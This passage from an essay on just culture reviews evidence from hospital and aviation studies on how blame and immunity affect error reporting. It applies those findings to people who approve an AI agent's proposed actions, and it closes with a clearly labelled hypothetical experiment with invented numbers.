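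The Spanish study by Lorenzo and colleagues shows that how behaviour is classified can depend a lot on who judges it. The researchers showed short animated videos of unsafe care to 318 health professionals and managers and 131 community and public representatives, including journalists and patient advocates. Each person sorted the behaviour in two of the seven videos into the three categories. Only 48.4 percent of the 2,610 usable answers matched the classification the researchers had agreed in advance, compared with about a third expected from random guessing.

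Agreement was highest for recklessness, at 67.4 percent, and lowest for at-risk behaviour, at 46 percent. This is a problem for approvers, because skipping a check under pressure usually counts as at-risk behaviour. In one video, a nursing assistant prepares the wrong medication and someone gives it to the wrong resident. Most participants called the preparation an honest error (55.9 percent) but called giving it to the wrong resident at-risk behaviour (72.9 percent). An approver's job is to verify, and participants were generally less forgiving of a failure to verify than of a slip.

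The researchers chose borderline behaviour, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary cases. Their reference answers were also only a consensus among colleagues. But managers use a just-culture guide mainly for unclear cases, the kind on which these participants disagreed.

#### The 2025 replacement

NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which replaced the 2018 guide in May 2025, partly addresses Dekker's objection. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together, and only after an investigation of the wider system has begun. At a software company, a similar rule would prevent the engineer's manager from assessing her alone.

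The substitution test now comes first, so the engineer in the original case would normally be cleared at that step. In the foresight test, assessors now consider whether there is any suggestion of recklessness or wilful neglect, rather than whether the person knowingly broke the procedure. That distinction mattered when the engineer switched off the check. Assessors must still decide where it lies, but two people with different jobs now make that decision.

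#### The restorative alternative

Dekker prefers to start with the harm rather than the category of behaviour. The 2025 tool opens with three of his questions: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose responsibility is it to meet that need? After the deletion, the customers need their records back and an honest explanation. The engineer may need support, and her colleagues need a review they can realistically carry out. The company has to pay for the recovery and keep backups, the developer should improve the screen, and the engineer owes everyone a full account of what she saw and assumed.

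This approach gives her obligations without first declaring her guilty, and it gives the customers more than news of a dismissal would. But it doesn't settle whether an engineer who switches off safety checks should keep her power to approve deletions. Someone still has to decide that, which may be why NHS England added Dekker's questions to the tests instead of replacing the tests.

Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, has gone further and adopted what it calls a restorative just and learning culture. It offers online training in the approach, according to the Social Partnership Forum's *Creating just and learning culture*. In *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), Kaur, de Boer and colleagues reported fewer suspensions and dismissals after the program began in 2016. They estimated its benefit at about £2.5 million a year, assuming that it had caused half of the fall in the trust's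 salary, legal and termination costs. Dekker and two of the trust's leaders co-wrote the paper, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

### Managers and vendors

Critics also complain that these methods examine frontline staff and leave out the people who designed their work. The NHS scenarios show that the methods can consider both. In one, a very ill patient gets no oxygen on the way to intensive care because nobody has opened the cylinder's valve. Six months earlier, the hospital had moved the job of turning cylinders on from porters to nurses, but only 22 percent of nurses had attended the training.

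The trainers' list of actions to assess includes those of the nurse, the doctor and the porter. It also covers a ward manager who did nothing about a confusing email announcing the change, and the committee chair who approved the email and had no plan to monitor training. A software company could likewise assess the manager who let an AI agent delete live data without a backup. Like a careless engineer, that manager might pass the substitution test if peers at similar companies do the same.

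In Flynn and Brennan's *Grounded accountability in life-and-death high-consequence healthcare settings* (2021), 41 clinicians, managers and board members at two Irish hospitals described critical incidents. Many described responsibility as shared between managers and frontline staff. This is some evidence that managers don't always exempt themselves. But each hospital's chief executive had appointed the person who helped identify the interviewees, and people may describe themselves as fairer than they are.

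Vendors are harder to include in just-culture programs. The cylinder in the scenario can hiss briefly even when its valve is closed, so it seems to be working, and the nurse later needed several minutes with the manufacturer's diagrams to understand it. Yet the trainers' list includes only actions by hospital staff. *Promote a culture of openness and learning*, from the British nursing regulator (NMC), comes closer to covering vendors because it lists the design of devices and products among the factors employers should consider.

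An employer can take a bad approval screen into account when it judges its engineer. It can't send the agent's developer for coaching, but it can demand a better screen, stop using the agent or sue. If it relies only on the five tests, it may treat its engineer fairly but leave the screen unchanged.

### Do just-culture programs work?

The largest recent gains come from Ain Shams Specialized Hospital in Cairo. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained 70 head nurses in eight sessions over a month. The head nurses practised sorting errors into the three categories, role-played giving feedback without blame and filled in mock incident reports. They and 400 staff nurses answered questionnaires before and after the program:

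| Measure | Possible range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurses' knowledge of just culture | 0–100 | 61.0 | 88.5 |
| Head nurses' rating of just culture at the hospital | 27–189 | 72.7 | 111.2 |
| Staff nurses' tendency to stay silent | 9–45 | 31.8 | 19.7 |
| How often staff nurses said they reported errors | 1–3 | 1.45 | 2.30 |

The staff nurses had not attended the sessions, so the results suggest that training their supervisors made the nurses more willing to speak up. But the study had no control group, and the hospital was also working to meet national accreditation requirements on patient safety, which could have had the same effect. The researchers were in the room while the nurses completed the forms, so some nurses may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody checked the answers against the number of incident reports the nurses filed.

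The published figures are also inconsistent. The table that sorts the 70 head nurses by level of knowledge accounts for only 50 of them, and the total score for error reporting after the program is one point higher than the sum of its component scores. Even after the program, the head nurses' average rating of the hospital was barely above the scale's midpoint of 108.

#### A survey of American hospitals

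*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) compared many hospitals using their answers to a survey about just culture, public quality ratings, and a national survey of hospital staff. Of the 457 hospitals approached, 270 responded, and 211 of those said they had adopted just culture, according to Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures”?* (2018).

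Adoption was not associated with the quality ratings, and it had not ended the fear of blame. Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that just over half of staff in the national survey felt their mistakes were held against them, and that scores for nonpunitive response to error had improved only modestly since 2007. Managers rated that response about 20 percent higher than their staff did. Edwards advised hospital leaders to be cautious about the model until someone proves it works.

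Four out of five hospitals say they have a just culture, but half of all staff still expect blame, so adopting the policy is not enough to remove that expectation. These results don't show that just culture fails when hospitals practise it, because a hospital could count as an adopter if it had a written policy that its managers ignored. The comparison group was also small, with only 59 hospitals that had not adopted the model, and a survey at one point in time can't show what would have happened without it.

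Some hospitals have reported better results. *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Results* (2016), from the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, describes a webcast the agency held that year about just-culture initiatives that had helped raise scores for nonpunitive response. The organizers chose those initiatives because they had succeeded, so they don't show what results are typical.

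Staff also seem to trust a hospital to learn from mistakes more than they trust it to treat them fairly. In the survey by Logroño and colleagues of 212 nurses at a hospital in Qatar, 88 percent of answers about learning from errors were positive, compared with 53 percent of answers about fair treatment.

#### Five Dutch organizations

The Dutch study *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* (van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why fear persists. It followed just-culture programs at two hospitals and three mental health organizations through interviews, discussions and observation. One organization held sessions where staff looked back on earlier accident investigations, and another ran a "safety café" where they talked about their own mistakes.

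Participants valued these conversations, but some found it difficult to hold a colleague to account once everyone had agreed not to blame individuals. Others worried that the health inspectorate or a medical court might read what they had said in the report, a risk one participant called a "Damocles sword". The researchers also found that after serious incidents, people outside the organization and senior managers, who worried more about reputation, pressed for someone to blame.

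An employer can promise to treat an approver fairly, but it can't bind a regulator, prosecutor or customer to that promise. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022), American nurses already feared being blamed individually for systemic errors before Vaught's conviction.

The five Dutch organizations volunteered, and the inspectorate had requested the research, so other organizations may find the work harder. The study didn't measure whether reporting or safety improved. The best way to find out would be to assign some hospitals to a program and others to none, which none of the Dutch, Cairo, and American studies did.

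### Air traffic controllers who follow AI advice

European aviation law protects frontline staff from punishment for actions that match their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) considers how these rules would apply to a controller who receives a "peculiar suggestion" from an AI assistant. The controller decides whether to follow it, as an approver does, but can't see how the system produced it.

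The two writers, both controllers, argue that the law's wording protects a controller who receives a suggestion from an AI. Controllers receive no formal training in AI, so whatever she does with the suggestion is consistent with her training and hard to blame. Her employer must train her properly, and the system's opacity is "an organisational responsibility". They think the definition of just culture probably needs to change and suggest reconsidering the line between negligence and honest mistakes, but they don't propose a new one.

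The argument is strongest when spotting the error requires knowledge of AI. It is weaker when a controller can see that the suggestion would send two aircraft towards each other, because ordinary training covers that. Similarly, the engineer may not know when an AI agent is likely to mislabel a storage volume, but she knows that deleting a volume without a backup is permanent.

Relying on training to judge fault also makes it easy for employers to avoid blame. A company could give its approvers an hour-long course on AI errors, then argue that any bad approval fell short of their training. It would be fair to assign approvers more of the blame only if the course helped them catch more bad proposals.

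In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan (2024) spreads responsibility more widely by suggesting safeguards for chief executives, middle managers and safety departments as well as frontline staff. Three experts reviewed a 48-question survey that European air traffic organizations use to assess their safety culture, and considered how AI assistants might change the answers. They foresaw both harm and benefits. The safeguards partly address the complaint that just culture overlooks managers, but the findings are forecasts by three people, not evidence from AI assistants in use.

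The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) wants firmer protection for controllers. Its paper *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) proposes that controllers should be free to decline an AI tool until it is clear who is liable for its errors. A software engineer with the same right could refuse to approve an agent's deletions until her employer stated in writing what she would be held responsible for. However, the paper leaves open what liability a controller would face if she declined a tool that would have prevented an accident.

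Under IFATCA's existing policy, a controller's responsibility should fall as automation increases and her ability to intervene decreases. The policy also holds that AI should only support controllers' decisions, never replace them. If employers follow this second rule, the first may do little to reduce controllers' responsibility, because someone who makes every final decision is always formally able to intervene.

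## Whether punishment reduces error reporting

A company that wants to know whether punishment makes its staff hide errors might start by counting incident reports. The count alone can mislead, because it depends both on how many errors people make and on how many of those they report:

reports = errors × share of errors reported

Suppose a hospital unit with a strict manager makes 100 errors and reports 10 percent of them, while a unit with an open manager makes 60 and reports 50 percent. The strict unit files 10 reports and the open unit files 30. The open unit looks three times as dangerous if the units are ranked by reports, although its staff make fewer errors.

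Comparisons over time have the same problem. If approvers report half as many harmful approvals after their employer dismisses a colleague, they may be checking more carefully or keeping quiet. To tell which, the employer needs a count of errors that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

### Edmondson's eight hospital units

The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson came across this problem when she expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors and found that they had more. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her 1996 paper of the same name.

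Trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. Preventable harm and near misses ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a questionnaire about their unit and its nurse manager.

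Units whose staff rated the manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). Detected errors also correlated with the quality of relationships in the unit (0.74) and with how well staff thought the unit performed (0.76).

Edmondson suspected that the well-led units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more. Several checks supported her:

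- She allowed for how ill the patients were, in case the best teams received the hardest cases. The result became slightly stronger.
- Drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with the quality of leadership.
- Among errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. Among errors that also appeared in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
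- A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed each unit and ranked all eight by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

The comparison between reports and charts is the most informative because, if well-led units really made more errors, the difference should have appeared almost as clearly in their charts as it did in their reports. But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 could still reflect a real difference in errors, and Edmondson accepted that she could not separate errors people made from errors investigators detected.

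Managers in the different units reacted very differently to mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those of the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. These units were in the same hospital, so a chief executive's promise not to punish honest errors may do little to reassure an approver whose own manager punishes them.

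The study gives weaker support to the narrower claim that punishment causes silence. Staff answered one questionnaire item about whether mistakes in the unit were "held against you". Units where staff felt safer from this had more detected errors, but the correlation was only 0.44 and not significant. The managers also differed in how well they coached staff and set direction, so fear of punishment may be only part of the reason for the gap in reporting.

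Researchers still disagree about how to interpret counts of reported errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe tested a questionnaire on safety practices with 1,685 nurses in 125 units, and treated fewer reported medication errors and falls as a sign of better safety. Edmondson's result suggests that staff may instead be leaving errors unreported. Researchers need an independent count of errors to tell which explanation is right.

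### How much harm American hospitals miss

Federal inspectors had clinicians read patients' medical records to get an independent count of harm, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured it. Not all of this harm was due to error. In the later of two reviews, the inspectors judged 43 percent of it preventable.

For the earlier review, the health department's inspector general examined the records of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Incident reporting systems had captured an estimated 14 percent of the harm, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. In July 2025 the office published a follow-up on patients who left hospital in October 2018, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. This time the inspectors found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions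 about 266 of them. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion memo, gives the number captured as 94, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds the share that remained unclear:

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
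| Unclear | Not given | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |

Hospitals seem to have improved, but the change in the last row explains some of the difference. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 percent of the captured events in 2018, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent. Hospitals therefore learned of much of this harm without needing anyone to admit a mistake.

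#### Why hospitals missed it

The most common explanation for missed events in 2018, given for 46 percent of them, was that staff saw them as known complications or side effects rather than harm. For another 20 percent, hospitals said the harm was hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Some hospitals required a report only if the patient died or suffered serious injury.

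Fear is not among the main reasons the hospitals gave, which is evidence against the view that punishment explains most missing reports. But an administrator may not know that a nurse kept quiet out of fear, and has little reason to tell a federal inspector. In the 2008 data, a quarter of all harm events went unreported even though staff commonly reported events of that kind. Fear or a busy shift could explain some of these.

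Hospitals did not always report events they knew about, even when the law required it. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, and they reported five. Maxwell lists a death after a five-day delay in surgery among the unreported events. Some hospitals had misunderstood the criteria, and others could not establish whether they had filed a report.

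Capturing errors also does little good unless hospitals act on them, and these hospitals often did not. Fierce Healthcare reports that the inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and changed something after 11.

#### What hospital staff expect

In the 2024 national survey of 284,036 staff at 445 American hospitals, 64 percent of answers about how leaders respond to errors were positive, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The questions covered whether leaders treat staff fairly, focus on learning and support those involved. The other 36 percent includes neutral answers, so it can't be read as the share of staff who expect punishment.

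The older finding that just over half of staff felt their mistakes were held against them came from a single question in an earlier version of the survey, so the two figures don't show that fear has fallen. Hospitals could submit newer answers in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026).

Surveys elsewhere show a similar pattern. *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Settings* (Azyabi, Karwowski and Davahli, 2021) reviewed 66 studies from around the world and found low scores both for nonpunitive response to error and for how often staff report events. This is consistent with fear suppressing reports, but most of the studies surveyed staff only once, so they can't show which came first. A badly run hospital could also score poorly on both for other reasons.

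### The prosecution of Dutch air traffic controllers

Aviation offers evidence from before and after a change in the risk of punishment. The best-known case began in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on December 10, 1998. A Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off when its pilots saw a truck towing a Boeing 747 across the runway, and they stopped in time.

*B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a case summary, describes how three people in the control tower contributed to the incident. An assistant controller, who had no screen that could show ground radar, misunderstood where a truck was. A trainee controller saw the truck at the edge of the runway on his own screen, assumed it had finished crossing and cleared the Delta jet for take-off. His coach was also supervising the whole tower. The stop-light buttons were new and ambiguously labeled.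 The trainee was in much the same position as a person who approves an AI agent's proposal, because he authorized an action based on what a colleague had told him and what he saw on a screen.

The Dutch air traffic control organization, LVNL, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about matters such as equipment, staffing and procedures. A prosecutor then charged the three people with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

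#### What happened to the reports

The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) recounts a talk in which LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, said the number of serious incidents LVNL reported about itself roughly halved. He said controllers refused to file such reports and told colleagues, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, which sets out LVNL's practices for other air traffic organizations, gives annual counts of reported incidents that air traffic control had caused:

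| Year | Reports | Court decision that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | None |
| 2001 | 36 | Two controllers fined |
| 2002 | 26 | All three found guilty, without penalty |
| 2003 | 27 | None |
| 2004 | 45 | None |

From 2000 to 2002 the reports fell by 42 percent, which is close to Brüggen's "roughly halved". If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large between two years chosen in advance would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But picking out the highest and lowest years makes a chance difference this large more likely.

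The timing of the fall fits a fear of prosecution better than a reaction to the final verdict. LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002, but most of the fall came before September of that year, while the case was moving through the courts. If the prosecution caused the fall, the prospect of a trial was enough to deter people from reporting, even though the worst penalty was a small fine that the appeal court later removed.

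The series has no figures from before the 1998 incident, so it can't show what was normal. There is also no independent count of incidents, and controllers shaken by the case may have made fewer mistakes. But according to CANSO, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. If so, LVNL lost more information than the counts show, because the missing reports were the most revealing.

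The recovery is harder to explain. Reports returned to 45 in 2004, two years before Dutch law began to protect people who report. Controllers may have relaxed once the case was over, or the talks between the aviation industry and the authorities may have reassured them.

LVNL had an interest in showing a large effect because it used the figures to argue for that immunity. It also says this is still one of the few documented cases of its kind in air traffic control, so much of the argument in this field about whether prosecution discourages reporting depends on a few dozen reports.

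#### The prosecutor's defence

Astrid Nienhuis, the prosecutor, believed the case had given just culture a solid start. She thought prosecution was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out of its affairs. An organization that investigates itself in private can protect its managers as well as its staff. Vanderbilt, for example, did not report its patient's death to the state.

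LVNL and prosecutors eventually reached an arrangement. LVNL now tells prosecutors directly about serious incidents and later shares what it has learned. Prosecutors don't pursue unintentional violations that they know about only from a report, unless there was gross negligence, and they can't use the report as evidence against the person who filed it. LVNL wrote in 2024 that there had been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years. The prosecution may have pushed both sides towards this agreement, but they could presumably have reached it without the conviction of three people.

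### Denmark's protection for people who report

Denmark changed the law in the opposite direction. From August 2001, pilots, controllers and other aviation staff had to report safety incidents, and the authorities could not prosecute them on the basis of those reports. According to *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament by the Leiden University psychologist Hudson, a person who reported within 72 hours was safe from both prosecution and workplace discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Anyone who leaked the reporter's identity could be punished.

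Danish controllers reported about 15 losses of separation (two aircraft coming closer than the rules allow) a year before the law, and 40 to 50 two years after it. Hudson attributes these figures to the head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control organization. Naviair received 980 reports of all kinds in the first year, 20 of them in the first 24 hours.

The counts of separation losses allow a rough estimate of how much controllers had kept to themselves. Suppose the true number of losses stayed the same. Controllers can't have reported more than all of them after the law, so there were at least 40 to 50 a year. The share they had reported before was therefore at most:

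15 ÷ 50 = 30 percent, or 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5 percent

By this estimate, Danish controllers had not reported at least six in ten losses of separation. The actual number of losses could have risen, but it would have had to triple within about two years to explain the change if controllers had become no more willing to report.

The Danish government's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) also records an increase of more than 75 percent in reports of incidents during flights. The authorities received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24 percent of them on air traffic. Analysts found many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway wrongly, the danger that had nearly caused a disaster at Schiphol, and the authorities and air traffic organizations then took action.

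Denmark simultaneously made reporting compulsory, kept the reports secret and gave immunity to the people who filed them, so the rise can't be credited to immunity alone. Reports had previously been voluntary, and journalists could obtain them on request. Some staff may have started reporting because the law now required it or because their names would stay out of the newspapers.

Immunity probably still mattered, because a controller who fears prosecution can ignore a duty to report an error that nobody else noticed. Approvers are in a similar position with near misses, which an AI agent's log doesn't reveal. A deployer could copy the Danish combination by requiring approvers to report near misses within a few days and promising, with narrow exceptions, not to discipline them for what they report.

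### American immunity for near misses

Before the Danish law, the US Federal Aviation Administration offered immunity from 1968 to 1971 to people who reported near misses between aircraft. This episode could provide a better test than the Danish law because the protection was both introduced and withdrawn. If fear of punishment suppresses reports, they should rise when the protection begins and fall when it ends. A long-term increase in air traffic could also explain the rise, but it would not produce the fall.

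Its successor, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has run since 1976. NASA collects the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. Hudson notes that the FAA can't offer much immunity because it enforces the rules. Protection covers only reports filed within ten days and excludes accidents and criminal activity. Hudson gives no counts for either American scheme.

The number of reports to NASA would be a poor measure of pilots' candour. Pilots who fear a penalty for breaking a rule have a strong reason to file, because the report can protect them, while those who made a dangerous mistake without breaking any rule gain nothing personally. A deployer that gave approvers immunity in return for reports should expect the same bias, with most reports covering errors that the log would have revealed anyway.

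### What a nurse says after a verdict and what she reports

Nursing organizations predicted that RaDonda Vaught's conviction in 2022 would discourage staff from reporting errors. Surveys of nurses are limited evidence of whether it did, because they record intentions, often while the verdict is still in the news. A nurse who says she will report fewer errors may be expressing anger, and may later report one because a patient needs urgent treatment. Another may say she would always report, because few people like to admit that they would hide a mistake.

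Edmondson's study gives some reason not to rely on such answers. Her questionnaire scored each unit's willingness to report errors, and the correlation between that score and detected errors was 0.55, which was not significant. Staff ratings of their manager's leadership correlated more strongly with detected errors.

A travel nurse told KFF Health News that she had almost stopped using overrides. That is a change in how she treated patients, not in what she reported. Her account does count against Hudson's claim that there was no evidence that the threat of criminal proceedings made aviation professionals more careful.

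To measure the verdict's effect on reporting, researchers could compare incident reports from Tennessee hospitals before and after March 2022 with those from other states. They would also need to review patients' charts, as Edmondson's investigators and the federal inspectors did, to see whether the number of errors had changed. Even then, they might underestimate the effect, because nurses across the country followed the trial and those in other states may have become more cautious too.

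### Fear compared with other reasons for silence

Some errors go unreported for reasons other than punishment. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 studies of the English NHS, found that lack of time, badly designed forms, a culture of blame and lack of feedback were obstacles to reporting.

In a survey of 581 clinicians at 11 NHS organizations, many said that fear of repercussions contributed to poor reporting. In focus groups at a mental health provider, many staff believed that incident reports were mainly meant to establish who had made a mistake so that somebody could take the blame. But the same groups named time as the biggest obstacle, and they were also frustrated at having to enter information that other systems already held.

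Staff also doubted that reports achieved anything. In a survey of 267 staff at five hospitals, a third had never reported an incident. Those who had reported one gave these answers:

| Experience after reporting | Share |
|---|---|
| Received feedback | 28% |
| Felt that the main problem had been solved | 33% |
| Noticed similar incidents happening again | 60% |

A nurse who reports an error, hears nothing and sees it happen again has a good reason not to report the next one, even if nobody has threatened her. Staff in this study who had received training were more likely to report, perhaps because the training helped, but they may also have been the staff who already cared most about reporting.

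The studies don't show how many reports each obstacle prevents. People may find it easier to tell a researcher that they were busy than that they were afraid. The obstacles can also reinforce each other, because someone who expects a report to cause trouble will find it hard to justify spending twenty minutes on the form. Louch and colleagues looked only at practice before 2022, when the NHS introduced a new approach to incidents, so the relative importance of these obstacles may have changed.

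Fear of reporting errors can ease without a change in the law. Staff at three ambulance services told researchers that a blame culture had once made them afraid to report, but that they now largely felt supported. The researchers interviewed 44 people about their impressions, so the study can't confirm that reporting rose.

Doubt that a problem will be fixed can also keep people from reporting it. Hudson describes a 1990 study at a petrochemical company, where the near misses that staff reported had different causes from the accidents. The reports concentrated on equipment and design because, Hudson explains, staff reported problems they thought the company could fix and accepted conflicting goals or poor organization as part of life. Approvers might likewise report a confusing button but not an impossible workload if they assume that managers will never reduce it.

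A deployer that promises not to punish honest errors may therefore see little change in reporting if its form is long and nobody replies. The easiest improvements might be a button on the approval screen that attaches the log automatically, and a short reply to every report. These would also make the effect of fear easier to measure, because if approvers still didn't report errors, lack of time and feedback would be less likely explanations.

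### Whether reports capture AI errors

A candid report is of limited use for improving an AI system if it doesn't mention the system. Hospital incident forms typically sort events into types such as falls, medication and equipment. A nurse who gives a wrong dose after following an AI recommendation could accurately file it as a medication error. Unless the form asks whether software suggested the action, the hospital may never connect her error with similar ones. Amazon similarly called an engineer's mistake "unrelated to AI" although he had followed an AI tool's advice.

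The inspectors' findings suggest that how approvers define a reportable event will affect reporting as much as fear of punishment does. An approver who corrects an AI agent's bad proposals every day could start to see them as a normal part of the job, as hospital staff did with complications, and so never report them as near misses.

American reports on medical devices cover only part of the problem. The Food and Drug Administration collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to devices, including AI software that it regulates as a device. Some AI tools that hospitals use, such as staff scheduling programs, are not medical devices. The idea of a malfunction also fits AI poorly. If a program misses an abnormality in 5 percent of scans, and its manufacturer has published that rate, a doctor who relies on it and misses a tumour may have no malfunction to report.

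In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most large American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance that encourages hospitals to share AI-related safety events voluntarily and confidentially. Confidentiality should reduce the fear of blame, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Maxwell could not count the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, because a 2005 federal law keeps those reports confidential. Voluntary reporting also depends on someone recognizing that AI played a part.

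Software companies that use AI agents have no national equivalent of these hospital systems. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require reports only of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. An engineer who nearly approves a disastrous deletion will therefore usually decide for herself whether to tell anyone.

#### Measuring the effect on approvers

None of the studies described here measured how blame affects error reporting by people who approve an AI system's actions. The hospital and aviation studies covered people doing other jobs. The experiments on people who review AI work measured how well the reviewers caught errors and how responsible they felt, but not whether they later admitted mistakes.

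A company with AI agents could study this more easily than a hospital, because it can create errors whose number it knows. It could send approvers harmless test proposals that look dangerous on inspection, and show them afterwards what they had approved. It would assign teams at random to one of two policies. One would allow discipline for a bad approval, and the other would protect anyone who reported an honest error promptly. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

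| | Discipline possible | Reporters protected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test proposals | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly approved | 100 | 120 |
| Reported by the approver | 20 | 72 |
| Share of errors reported | 20% | 60% |
| Errors not reported | 80 | 48 |

In this example, approvers make 20 fewer errors under the threat of discipline, as its supporters hope, but they also explain far fewer of the errors they make. If the company ignores its reports, discipline is the better policy. Protection is better if the company uses the 72 explanations it receives under that policy to redesign the approval screen, and the new screen prevents more than 20 errors beyond those it could have prevented using the 20 explanations given under discipline.
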